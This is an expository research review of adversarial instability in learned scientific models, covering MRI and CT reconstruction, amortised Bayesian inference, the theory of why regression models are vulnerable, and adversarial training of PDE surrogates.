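The patent application *Methods and Systems for Improving Generalization and Performance of Seismic Machine-Learned Models* (2025) describes choosing the frequencies of added noise to make a seismic model perform worse, as part of developing a better one. Because it only proposes a method, it isn't evidence of how often seismic models fail.

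To test learned full-waveform inversion convincingly, researchers would also need to simulate waves through the false map the network produces under attack and compare them with the altered recording. If the waves matched to within the measurement error, the data would be consistent with both the true map and the false one, and a conventional method could make the same mistake. A clear mismatch would mean that the network's map was inconsistent with its input.

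## Are learned reconstruction methods less stable than older ones?

Learned methods for reconstructing medical images can be unstable, but older methods also fail when researchers design perturbations against them. Measured by average image error, many networks trained on noisy data have been at least as robust as an older method. But average error is a poor guide to whether a method will add a small false detail, and recent attacks have been designed to make networks add such details.

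### Two images with almost the same measurements

An inverse problem is the task of recovering a cause, image or parameter from indirect measurements, such as mapping the underground from seismic recordings or turning a scanner's readings into an image. These problems are hard because very different causes can produce almost the same measurements.

Take an image with only two pixels, of brightness a and b, and a scanner that gives two readings:

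s = a + b  
t = 0.01 × (a − b)

Uniform tissue, with a = b = 1, gives readings of 2 and 0. A bright spot beside a dark one, with a = 2 and b = 0, gives 2 and 0.02. A small error in t is enough to confuse the two.

A method that reconstructs both images correctly has to turn a difference of 0.02 in the readings into a difference of √2, or 1.41, between the images. It must therefore amplify some errors 71-fold, however it works. A less accurate method needs less amplification. If A is the scanner, x and x′ are the two images, and e and e′ are the sizes of the method's errors on them, then

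amplification ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − e − e′) / ‖Ax − Ax′‖

With an error of 0.5 on each image, the minimum falls from 71 to 21.

If the scanner didn't record t at all, the two images would give identical readings. A scanner's kernel is the set of image changes it can't detect. An MRI scanner measures how strongly waves of different lengths and directions contribute to the image, and it often skips most of them to save time. Any pattern made only of skipped waves is in the kernel.

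Older methods fill this gap with a simple assumption. Sparse regularisation finds an image that fits the readings and has a simple description. One version, total-variation (TV) minimisation, finds the image with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels among those that fit the readings to within the expected noise. If the expected noise is 0.02 or more, TV minimisation returns a uniform image in both of the cases above, so it is stable but misses the bright spot.

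A network learns its assumption from training images and is trained to reproduce their details. Suppose it has learned to reconstruct the bright spot from readings of 2 and 0.02, and it receives readings of 2 and 0 from uniform tissue. If its output hardly changes, it shows a bright spot that isn't there, which researchers call a hallucination. If it correctly shows uniform tissue, it must amplify noise 71-fold.

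Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2025) prove general versions of this argument in *The Troublesome Kernel*. A method that performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from that image to another, and a method that performs too well on two or more can hallucinate or be unstable. They also show that where these failures occur, they aren't rare events, and that standard training may encourage them. These results cover every reconstruction method, old or new. Any method has to give up some detail to be stable, but training for accuracy alone doesn't push a network to do so.

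### Six networks tested in 2020

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, brought the problem to wide attention. They tested four networks for MRI and two for CT in three ways. They searched for tiny changes that would ruin the reconstructed image. They added small but visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", to see whether the networks would reproduce them. They also gave the networks more readings than in training, which should improve the image. A dash in the table means the main article gives no result.

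| Network | Training images | Tiny worst-case change | Small added detail | More readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | Severe damage | Preserved | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | Severe damage | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | Severe damage | Partly lost | No better |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | – | Blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 | Medical CT | Moderately unstable | – | Worse image |
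| Ell 50 | Ellipses, for CT | – | Lost | Much worse image |

A network that loses an added detail responds too little to a real change, while one that fails under tiny worst-case changes responds too much to unimportant ones. Antun and colleagues found that networks that were very stable in one of these tests tended to be very unstable in the other, which is the trade-off the kernel argument predicts.

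The recomputed truth is easy to obtain in these tests because the researchers altered an image slightly and then simulated a scan of it. The correct output was the altered image, which looked the same as the original, so the artefacts were real errors. In one AUTOMAP test, a small heart drawn on a brain image gradually vanished from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew.

Antun and colleagues also gave the altered readings to sparse-regularisation methods, which still produced good images. So the readings contained enough information, and the networks were at fault. But the researchers had designed the perturbations to disrupt the networks, and didn't search for the ones that would most harm the older methods.

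They also argue that harmful perturbations aren't necessarily rare. When they took a harmful perturbation of Deep MRI and added random noise a quarter its size, the artefact remained. But that would happen even if random noise almost never caused the artefact on its own. In the earlier linear model with 10,000 inputs, random noise a quarter the size of the worst perturbation would typically change its effect by only 0.25%. So the test shows that a harmful perturbation doesn't have to be exact, but not that ordinary noise is likely to resemble one.

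### Attacking the older methods too

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked TV minimisation as well as networks. For each method, they ran PGD from several starting points to find the change in the readings, up to a set Euclidean norm, that caused the largest image error. TV minimisation computes its image over many iterations, so they wrote out a limited number of these as one calculation and differentiated through it.

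The table shows their results for real knee scans, as average image error in percent. UNet cleans up a rough reconstruction. TiraFL learns the whole conversion from readings to image. ItNet alternates between a network and a correction that makes the image more consistent with the readings.

| Method | No perturbation | 1% attack | 2.5% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV minimisation | 8.39 | 10.34 | 12.96 |
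| UNet | 8.18 | 8.67 | 9.84 |
| TiraFL | 7.98 | 8.60 | 10.19 |
| ItNet | 7.08 | 7.67 | 9.20 |

The larger attack added 4.6 points to the error of TV minimisation but only 1.7 to 2.2 points to the networks' errors. The true gap could be wider, because the shortened calculation may have weakened the attack on TV minimisation.

Genzel and colleagues also tested random noise as a control. On simulated images of ellipses, 8% random noise led to an error of 5.5% for TV minimisation and 2.5% for ItNet, while attacks of the same size led to errors of 20.7% and 19.0%. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered a great deal for both methods. Attacks produced about 3.8 times the error of random noise for TV minimisation and 7.6 times for ItNet, whose ratio was higher because its error under random noise was so low.

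Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, designed perturbations against each of four methods and tested them on all four. They used ten knee images, reconstructed from a quarter of the normal readings. The older method was ℓ1 minimisation, a form of sparse regularisation that favours images describable with few wavelets. Perturbations designed against it harmed it significantly but affected a U-Net only mildly, and the reverse was also true. This explains why sparse regularisation had looked immune in the tests by Antun and colleagues.

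Another of the four methods, ConvDecoder, is a network that needs no training images because the researchers fit it to each scan separately. It was also vulnerable, so training can't be the only cause of the vulnerability. Darestani and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by robustness, because a search may find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another.

### Why the studies disagree about networks

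Attacking only the networks made the older methods look better than they were, but that doesn't explain why Antun and colleagues' networks failed so badly and Genzel and colleagues' didn't. Genzel and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of noise in the training data. They trained two copies of ItNet on handwritten digits, one with random noise added to the readings and one without. The error of the copy trained without noise rose sharply at an attack size of about 15%.

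Training on real scans can cause the same problem. Researchers often compute the "true" image from a full scan, then delete some of the readings to create the network's input. Any noise in the remaining readings is also in the "true" image, so training rewards the network for reproducing it.

Training noise can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP's training data contained random noise and the network was still unstable. AUTOMAP's design isn't a sufficient explanation either, because TiraFL also learns the whole mapping from readings to image, and it withstood the attacks. The attacks may also have differed in strength. Antun and colleagues presented their results mainly as pictures, as Genzel and colleagues point out, which makes the two sets of attacks hard to compare. Running both attacks on AUTOMAP and TiraFL with the same budgets would help explain why the results differed.

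The choice of readings also affects stability. In their main knee test, Genzel and colleagues kept readings along 50 lines through a central point, about 17% of a full scan. Both TV minimisation and a network were less robust with parallel lines, even though these covered 23% of a full scan. The parallel lines left vertical features of the image closer to the kernel.

The amount of noise matters too. According to *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022), networks often can't reach high accuracy with even a little noise, but can be very robust relative to the noise when there is a lot. The ellipse tests fit this pattern. Without noise, TV minimisation had an error of 0.4% and ItNet 1.5%, but ItNet did better once random noise reached 2%.

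### False details

*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes an attack meant to insert a chosen detail that isn't in the patient. The researchers attacked a U-Net and E2E-VarNet, a more advanced network that Darestani and colleagues had also tested. They write that their results contradict Genzel and colleagues' finding of resilience, and that the field has not reached a consensus.

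Both results could be right, because a false detail that a doctor could mistake for a tumour may hardly affect the average error. Each knee image in Genzel and colleagues' test had 102,400 pixels. If a false spot covered 100 of them and changed each by the image's typical brightness, the spot alone would be an error of √(100/102,400), or 3.1%. Combined with UNet's normal error of 8.18%, it would bring the total to only about 8.8%, close to the effect of the 1% attack.

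Under their strongest attacks, Genzel and colleagues saw false ellipses in the simulated images and false small vessels in the fatty tissue around the knee. TV minimisation mostly blurred the knee images instead, and a doctor would probably recognise blurring more easily as a fault.

A false detail can come from the altered readings rather than from a flaw in the network. TV minimisation showed the same false ellipses when Genzel and colleagues gave it the readings they had altered to attack ItNet, because the attack had put evidence of ellipses into the readings. To find the cause of a false spot, a tester could calculate how much a real spot of the same shape and brightness would change the readings. If an attacker makes that exact change, the readings are those of a patient with the spot, and a good method should show it. The network is flawed if a much smaller change produces the same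 spot.

Newer reconstruction methods use diffusion models, the type of model GenCast uses for weather. They alternate between making the image more realistic and matching it to the readings. If a detail appears in only some of the images from repeated runs, the readings probably don't determine it. But a detail that appears in all of them could still be false if similar details were common in the model's training data.

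*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) proposes making the realism steps more robust to deal with false details. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) addresses the fundamental limits on avoiding such details and ways to assess them. Studies that attack diffusion models and older methods equally hard are difficult to find. Genzel and colleagues did not test generative methods but expected them to be about as robust as the networks they tested.

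### Networks that output a probability distribution

A Bayesian method can give a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced the data, instead of a single answer. In the two-pixel example, if the error in t has a standard deviation of 0.02, the readings determine a − b only to within a standard deviation of 2. The posterior is then wide enough to include both uniform tissue and the bright spot.

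The conventional way to compute a posterior, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), can require a great deal of computation for every new observation. Amortised Bayesian inference does most of the work in advance. Researchers draw many sets of parameters θ, simulate data y from each, and train a network q to minimise the average of

−log q(θ | y)

This is low when the network gives a high probability to the parameters that produced the data. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, q approaches the true posterior. Once trained, the network processes each new observation in a single pass.

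Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, used PGD to find the small change d in the data that would change the posterior most. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = average of log [ q(θ | y) / q(θ | y + d) ], with θ drawn from q(θ | y)

D is zero if the two distributions are the same. For two bell curves of equal width, D is half the squared distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 and a shift of ten gives 50.

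The tests covered six simulated problems, including an epidemic, a predator and its prey, a neuron's voltage and images of handwritten digits. In all six, the attack changed the posterior more than random noise of the same size did. The difference was several orders of magnitude in every problem except a simple linear one.

D measures only how much the prediction changes, and an attack can also move the true posterior a lot. The digit images had 784 pixels, each with noise of standard deviation 0.05, so the total noise was typically about 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. The largest attack had a size of only 0.5, but if it were all in one informative direction, it would be ten times the normal noise in that direction and could shift a correct posterior by up to ten standard deviations.

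Gloeckler and colleagues therefore made three further checks:

- **Simulated data.** They drew parameters from the attacked posterior and simulated new data from them. These matched neither the original nor the altered data. In one example, the neuron's voltage had a single spike, but the inferred parameters produced two.
- **Coverage.** They counted how often the true parameters fell inside the region that should contain them with a given probability. Under strong attacks, they did so far too rarely, because the network had become confident in wrong values.
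- **Recomputed truth.** For three of the problems, they used MCMC to estimate the true posterior for the altered data. In the digit problem it had hardly moved, while the network's posterior had changed drastically.

The MCMC results are strong evidence of a fault in the network. The evidence from the epidemic problem is less clear, because the true posterior also changed substantially. In one example, the altered data showed infections rising again after the outbreak had nearly ended, which the simulator can't produce.

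For the linear problem, the researchers could calculate the most that any attack could change the true posterior. Attacks changed the outputs of some networks trained on 1,000 simulations by far more than this limit, but for most networks trained on 100,000, the change was close to it. The excess sensitivity in that problem came largely from a lack of training data.

### Making the posterior more stable

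For a small change d, the divergence is approximately

D ≈ ½ dᵀ I d

where I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the posterior changes in each direction of the data. Gloeckler and colleagues added a penalty on the trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, to the training loss. The trace is at least as large as the sensitivity in the worst direction, and a computer can estimate it without searching for adversarial examples. In one comparison, training took 250 seconds with the penalty, 60 without it, and 770 when the network trained on adversarial examples.

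A moderate penalty made the posteriors much more stable with little loss of accuracy on ordinary data, but it also made them too broad. With a very strong penalty, the network would return the same prior, the distribution assumed before any data arrived, whatever the data. The method also worked on a more realistic problem, in which a network inferred 31 properties of a crab nerve circuit from three voltage recordings.

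Adding random noise to the training data hardly helped, although it had helped Genzel and colleagues' networks. A likely reason is that the simulated data already contained noise, which in the digit problem was larger than the added noise. Combining ten networks didn't help much either.

Later work on related methods also suggests that a Bayesian approach doesn't automatically protect a model. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) studied Bayesian neural networks, which replace each weight with a probability distribution. Earlier studies had claimed that these networks were inherently robust. Feng and colleagues found errors in those studies and broke the networks with fairly simple attacks, including networks trained with an MCMC method. Their tests covered classification, so they don't show how often amortised inference fails.

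*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) instead builds the worst-case perturbation into the calculation of the posterior. These posteriors were consistently more robust in experiments, and the researchers proved limits on their expected error on new data. Most of these results apply only to linear regression. For more complex models, Gloeckler and colleagues point to a method that Dax and colleagues developed in astrophysics. It uses the probability of the data under each set of parameters to detect and correct a bad posterior. The method doesn't work for many simulators because researchers can't calculate this probability for them.

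## Is the vulnerability inherent in learned models?

Standard training often leaves a model with the wrong sensitivities, but no known result shows that this is unavoidable for learned models in general. "Inherent" could mean that the vulnerability is common, that standard training produces it by default, or that no learned model can avoid it. The experiments described so far mainly address how common it is, and they don't establish an overall rate. The two stronger claims depend on why the instability arises. Much of the theory concerns classifiers, but a regression model has no class boundary to cross, so an explanation developed for classifiers applies to regression only if it explains why a model learns the wrong sensitivities.

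### Many inputs

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, studied why classifiers withstand large random noise but fail under small chosen changes. Suppose an input lies at a distance ε from a flat boundary between two classes, and someone adds a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ, which is larger than ε. They proved that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

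½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of inputs. The probability falls exponentially with n because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the one that matters. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, and noise five times as large as the smallest successful attack, the limit is below 10⁻²⁷.

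Trained networks follow the formula's trend but not its values. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and found successful attacks on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. With noise up to five times the size of the attack, at least one perturbation fooled the network on 2.6% of the images. With noise up to ten times the size, the figure was 41%, although the formula allows only about 0.02%. Either the networks' decision boundaries curve over such distances, or the attacks missed some smaller perturbations that would have fooled the networks.

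The formula applies to regression almost unchanged. If a model is nearly linear around an input, and a tester counts any rise in the output above some limit as a failure, the inputs at that limit form a flat boundary. The formula then gives a stricter form of the square-root law from the example with 10,000 inputs.

But this explains only why a chosen direction does more harm than a random one, not why the harm is large. Even an exact model would show the same gap between the two. The other theorems by Sutton and colleagues do conclude that most inputs are vulnerable, but they assume that the two classes lie close together, which has no equivalent in regression.

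### Redundant inputs

Training corrects a model only in directions in which the training data vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) examines the other directions. Each training step changes a neuron's first-layer weights by a combination of training inputs. If all those inputs lie in a linear subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps the random values it had before training, so the network's response to perpendicular perturbations depends on those values.

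In the simple case of the model with two thermometers that always agree, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so training can correct their sum but not their difference. A linear model that starts with weights of 4.5 and −4.5 becomes 5x₁ − 4x₂, while one that starts with both weights at zero becomes the average of the two readings.

For a two-layer network with standard starting weights, Melamed and colleagues proved that the gradient in the perpendicular directions is very likely to be at least

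√( kℓ / (2md) )

where ℓ of the d input directions are perpendicular to the data, and k of the m neurons are active. The heat-exchanger surrogates had 102 inputs that varied in only three independent ways, so ℓ would be 99. With half its neurons active, a two-layer network trained on such data would have a perpendicular gradient of at least 0.49. If its inputs and output have a typical size of 1, changing each input by about 0.2 in the worst pattern could shift the output by about 1.

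Melamed and colleagues studied classifiers, but a network trained on squared error also changes its first-layer weights by combinations of inputs, so the bound on the gradient holds for regression too. Real data are only roughly flat. In CIFAR-10, for example, 216 of the 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance. The data vary a little in the remaining directions, but a model gains little accuracy by fitting that variation.

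This explanation fits the regression evidence best. It explains why the heat-exchanger network was too sensitive to isolated spikes and why the fluid surrogates failed on fine ripples.

Melamed and colleagues also showed that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, can make the network much less sensitive in the perpendicular directions. This clearly improves a classifier, because no real image lies in those directions. But heating one point of a wall more strongly has some real effect on the fluid, and a less sensitive surrogate could underestimate it. To predict that effect correctly, the surrogate needs more varied data or known physics.

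### Fitting noisy data too closely

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem about models that memorise noise, and they stated it for regression. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples with d inputs each, and the recorded answers contain random noise of variance σ². If the model's mean squared training error is below σ² by a margin ε, it has fitted some of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, is then very likely to be at least of order

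(ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof uses isoperimetry, the property that a smooth function of d well-spread inputs has nearly the same value almost everywhere when d is large. Such a function is unlikely to match n noisy answers, and if its Lipschitz constant is L, the probability that it does is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

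For example, with 10,000 training examples of 1,000 inputs each and ε/σ equal to 1, a model with 10,000 parameters has just enough to fit the data, and its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 32. With a million parameters the minimum falls to about 3, and with 10 million to about 1. A smooth fit therefore needs about d times as many parameters as the smallest model that can fit the data, where d is the number of inputs. Bubeck and Sellke suggest, in an estimate they call highly speculative, that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images, might need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion at the time.

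The theorem covers fewer scientific models than its name suggests:

- **The answers must be noisy.** Without noise, the true function might itself be a smooth, perfect fit. A surrogate trained on a deterministic solver has practically no random noise in its answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.
- **The model must fit the noise.** A model trained on river flows or wind power escapes the theorem if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.
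- **The inputs must be well spread.** *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption, but the minimum then shrinks to about √(n/p), which is below 1 for any model with more parameters than examples. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, kept the factor d for inputs with more frequent extreme values. His result requires the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, to be at most about 61 times the number of examples.
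- **The Lipschitz constant describes the worst place.** Bubeck and Sellke point out that the average squared gradient can still be extremely small, so most inputs could be safe.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) analysed two simplified networks that fit regression data exactly. The first, a random-features model, is a two-layer network that keeps its random first layer and trains only the output weights. With noisy data, many inputs and common activation functions, its sensitivity to input changes grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of examples, however large the network is. The second, a neural tangent kernel model, approximates a network whose weights barely move during training. If its activation function treats positive and negative values alike, it becomes robust once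 the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples times the input dimension.

In simulations of the kernel model, the sensitivity with the activation function tanh levelled off at about ten times the value with x². The choice of activation function can therefore greatly affect sensitivity, even when the number of parameters is the same.

### Linear regression has the same weakness

Adversarial vulnerability does not require a neural network. Ribeiro and Schön studied the minimum-norm solution, the usual choice for a linear model with more weights than training examples. Among all sets of weights that fit the data exactly, it has the smallest Euclidean length. With fewer weights than examples, the method is ordinary least squares.

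The table applies their formulas to independent inputs of equal variance, with a noise variance of 1 and true weights with a squared length of 1. A model's sensitivity is the length of its weight vector, and the mismatch is the length of the difference between its weights and the true ones.

| Inputs per training example | Squared sensitivity | Squared mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
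| 0.9 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The model is most vulnerable when it has about as many inputs as examples, because it then needs large weights to fit the noise. With ten inputs per example, it can fit the noise with small weights spread over many inputs. Ribeiro and Schön hold the correct answer fixed during an attack, and by that measure the model with ten inputs per example is by far the least sensitive. But if the perturbation is a real change in the inputs, the mismatch determines the harm. That model's mismatch is 1.0, the same as for a model that ignores its inputs.

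An ordinary test would reveal these faults, because the inputs vary equally in every direction and the test error is the noise variance plus the squared mismatch. But real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If a model's weight is wrong by 10 in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of only 0.01, this adds (10 × 0.01)² = 0.01 to the mean squared error on ordinary data, but a perturbation of 0.1 in that direction shifts the prediction by 1.

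A minimum-norm linear model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data almost as well as possible, because it absorbs the noise in directions that barely affect ordinary predictions. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that the model's error under attack nevertheless grows without limit unless the noise is small enough. The paper proves the same for ridge regression, which penalises large weights, if the penalty is too weak.

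These results rule out any explanation that depends on something unique to neural networks. The river-flow and image-reconstruction experiments support this conclusion, since the attacks harmed a conventional model more than the networks tested alongside it.

### An uncertainty principle for neural networks?

In the five-field study, Zhang and colleagues wrote that it "remains unresolved" whether the vulnerability comes from poor data and design or from neural networks themselves, but they suggest in their conclusion that it is "an inherent property". They give two reasons. The first is that training creates sharp boundaries between concepts. This makes sense for a classifier, but a pressure field has no classes to separate. The second is an "uncertainty principle of neural networks".

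Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, derived the principle from a network's loss. They fix the correct label, treat the loss as a function of the input, and rescale it to a function ψ whose square integrates to 1. They then state that

σₓ · σₚ ≥ ½

Here σₓ is the spread of ψ² along one input, and σₚ is meant to measure the typical gradient of ψ along that input. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle has the same form, with a particle's position and momentum in place of the input and the gradient. They associate a small σₓ with accuracy and a large σₚ with vulnerability, and conclude that a network can't be both extremely accurate and extremely robust.

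The inequality holds for any smooth function that falls to zero far away, including the error of a linear model or a conventional solver, so it is not specific to neural networks. The derivation leaves the imaginary unit out of the momentum formula. This omission would make σₚ² negative, but using the average squared gradient fixes it. In quantum physics, ψ² is the probability of finding a particle at each position, and the inequality limits what an experiment can measure. A network's loss has no such meaning, so the analogy adds no evidence that the vulnerability is inherent in learned models.

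The inequality also can't limit the size of an error, because the rescaling removes it. Suppose the loss has a bell-shaped peak of height A:

loss(x) = A · e^(−x²/4s²)

Then σₓ = s and σₚ = 1/(2s), so their product is exactly ½ however large or small A is. A network with negligible loss everywhere therefore satisfies the inequality, as does a very inaccurate one. Also, not every loss falls to zero far away. If the loss is constant over a limited range of inputs, its gradient there is zero, so the product is zero and the inequality fails.

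The experimental evidence comes from image classifiers, and some of it contradicts the claim. On handwritten digits, between the first and fiftieth passes through the training data, one network's ordinary accuracy rose from 98.65% to 99.57% and its accuracy under attack from 90.88% to 98.27%. A second network also improved on both measures, and a third became more accurate but less robust. On CIFAR-10, all three networks tested became more accurate but ended up less robust. Zhang and Meng later plotted σₓ and σₚ during training in *Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Neural Network Vulnerabilities* (2024) and found that one tended to rise as the other fell. These results show that a trade-off occurs in some networks, but not that it is inevitable.

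### Trained and randomised networks

Zhang and colleagues suggested that networks with partly random weights might avoid adversarial vulnerability, because less training would create fewer sharp boundaries. They used a fully trained network and a randomised one to solve the two-dimensional Poisson equation, then attacked both with FGSM. The table shows how much the attack changed each network's mean squared error, as a multiple of that network's original error.

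| Attack size | Randomised network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.442 | 0.390 |
| 0.05 | 0.539 | 1.459 |
| 0.10 | 0.087 | 0.882 |
| 0.15 | 0.053 | 2.092 |
| 0.20 | 0.273 | 3.109 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 3.304 |
| 0.30 | 0.379 | 4.061 |

The randomised network's error changed less at every attack size except the smallest, but an attack of 0.05 changed it ten times as much as an attack of 0.15. The worst perturbation within a larger limit can't do less harm than the worst within a smaller one, so FGSM must have missed the worst case. The measure also leaves out the sign of the change, so a low value could mean that the attack slightly improved the prediction.

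Dividing by the original error makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the randomised network started with ten times the error of the trained one, a change of 0.379 times that error would be nearly as large in absolute terms as the trained network's 4.061. If the inputs are the two position coordinates, as is usual for such networks, the test is also weak evidence about models with thousands of inputs. Testing both networks with several sets of random weights and searching the whole area around each point would be much more informative, and easy with two inputs.

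Bombari and colleagues' theory shows that random weights don't always prevent vulnerability, since the random-features model that stayed vulnerable at every size is itself a randomised network. Their theorem requires noisy data and many inputs, so it doesn't contradict the Poisson result. The proposal also fits poorly with the uncertainty principle, because if the inequality made every neural network vulnerable, randomised networks would be vulnerable too.

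### Can a learned model be robust?

Not every neural network is vulnerable. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, a network with two neurons can output the first thermometer's reading exactly. If that reading is the true answer, the network has no recomputed-truth error under any perturbation. It is harder to tell whether a model can learn to be robust from data.

Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, calculated how well the best possible method for learning a smooth function could do when an attacker perturbs its inputs. They found that its largest error behaves like the usual error without an attack plus the most that the true function can change under the perturbation. Even a perfect model would have the second term, because they compare its prediction on the perturbed input with the true value at the original input.

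Peng and Yang (2025) extended the analysis to average errors in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*. Below a critical attack size, the best achievable error shrinks as fast as it would without an attack. They constructed a method that achieves this rate by fitting simple polynomials to small regions of the input space.

This is strong evidence against unavoidable vulnerability, but it assumes that the training data fill the whole input space, which rules out redundant inputs. Filling that space is infeasible when there are many inputs. If all that is known about a function is that its slope is limited, the best achievable error typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with two inputs, but about 5 × 10³⁰ times as much with 100. A robust weather model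 therefore has to rely on more specific knowledge, such as physical laws or the fact that distant places have little immediate effect on each other.

The experiments in earlier sections also show that a model's vulnerability depends on its design and training. Vulnerability differed enormously among forecasting models attacked on the same electricity data, as did sensitivity among surrogates trained on the same convection simulations. In Gloeckler and colleagues' linear problem, more training data removed most of the excess sensitivity.

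The claim that standard training produces the vulnerability by default is well supported in two cases. In the first, the inputs are redundant and the model has starting weights that training never corrects. In the second, the model closely fits noisy target values. Many scientific models have highly redundant inputs, but the size of the resulting error depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the data, so the vulnerability is not necessarily severe.

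Inverse problems are the main exception to the argument that vulnerability can be avoided, but the trade-off between detail and stability described in the previous section applies to every reconstruction method, learned or not.

Researchers could separate these explanations by taking a solver with about 100 inputs and training the same network on data in which those inputs vary in 3, 30 or 100 independent ways, with and without noise in the answers. They would measure the sensitivity mismatch each time. If redundancy is the main cause, the mismatch should fall as the inputs become more independent, even without noise. If fitting noise matters more, the mismatch should fall sharply when the noise is removed or training stops earlier.

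## Which training methods make these models more stable, and at what cost?

Training on perturbed inputs can make a surrogate much more stable if each input is paired with its own correct output. In one study, training on 242 extra states kept a turbulence surrogate running for 721 steps instead of 21. But researchers have tested these methods mostly on small problems, often with the same kind of attack they used in training.

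### Adversarial training with the right answers

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another. For a surrogate f with adjustable weights θ, a true map F and a perturbation budget ε, it solves

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + d) − F(x + d)‖² ]

The inner step searches for the perturbation d that increases the model's error the most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Training alternates between the two steps because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do.

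An image classifier can reuse the old label, F(x), but a surrogate trained this way would learn to ignore changes that have real effects. In the example with two thermometers, the true answer is the first reading, but the readings always agree in the training data. Suppose training adds small, independent random changes to both readings. The best linear model gives both thermometers equal weight if every example keeps its old answer, but returns exactly the first reading if every answer is recomputed. The old answer is still the right one if the changes represent faulty readings of an unchanged temperature.

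Sun compared several kinds of extra training for Fourier neural operators. The table shows the squared error that a solver-integrated attack added after each kind of training, as a percentage of the error it added to the original network.

| Extra training | Burgers | Darcy flow |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations, old answers | 467 | 38 |
| Random perturbations, recomputed answers | 87 | 50 |
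| Attacks on prediction change | 64 | 41 |
| Attacks on old-truth error | 61 | 37 |
| Attacks on recomputed-truth error | 33 | 18 |

On Burgers' equation, extra training that paired altered inputs with the original solutions made the network almost five times as vulnerable as no extra training. On Darcy flow, reusing the original solutions did no such harm, perhaps because randomly switching scattered cells hardly changes the true flow.

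Solver-integrated training, in the last row, starts from a trained network, attacks each batch of inputs using an attack that includes the solver, and trains only on the results. It did best in both columns, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training. When Sun tried a range of attacks on the Burgers networks, training on random perturbations with recomputed answers gave the lowest worst-case error on familiar inputs, and solver-integrated training was best only on unfamiliar ones.

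It also made the Darcy network more accurate on shifted data, but the network didn't have the lowest error on data like its original training set. The network's largest sensitivity mismatch nearly doubled, from 0.0013 to 0.0024. An attack can add less squared error even when the mismatch is larger, because the added error also depends on the network's existing error and on whether the mismatch aligns with it.

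For the Navier–Stokes equations, the solver needed so much memory and time that Sun stopped after six rounds. The error fell on 1,015 of 1,442 test datasets, but Sun did not compare the method with training methods that need less computation.

### Using the equation instead of the solver

Physical knowledge can sometimes replace the solver's answers. An early example is *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (2022), in which Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh searched for realistic operating conditions where models of aircraft performance broke known physical rules, then trained the models to reduce those violations.

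StablePDENet, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses the residual, which measures how far an output is from satisfying the equation. Many linear equations have the form Au = Ba, where a is the input and u the solution. The residual of a model f is then

r(a) = A f(a) − B a = A (f(a) − F(a))

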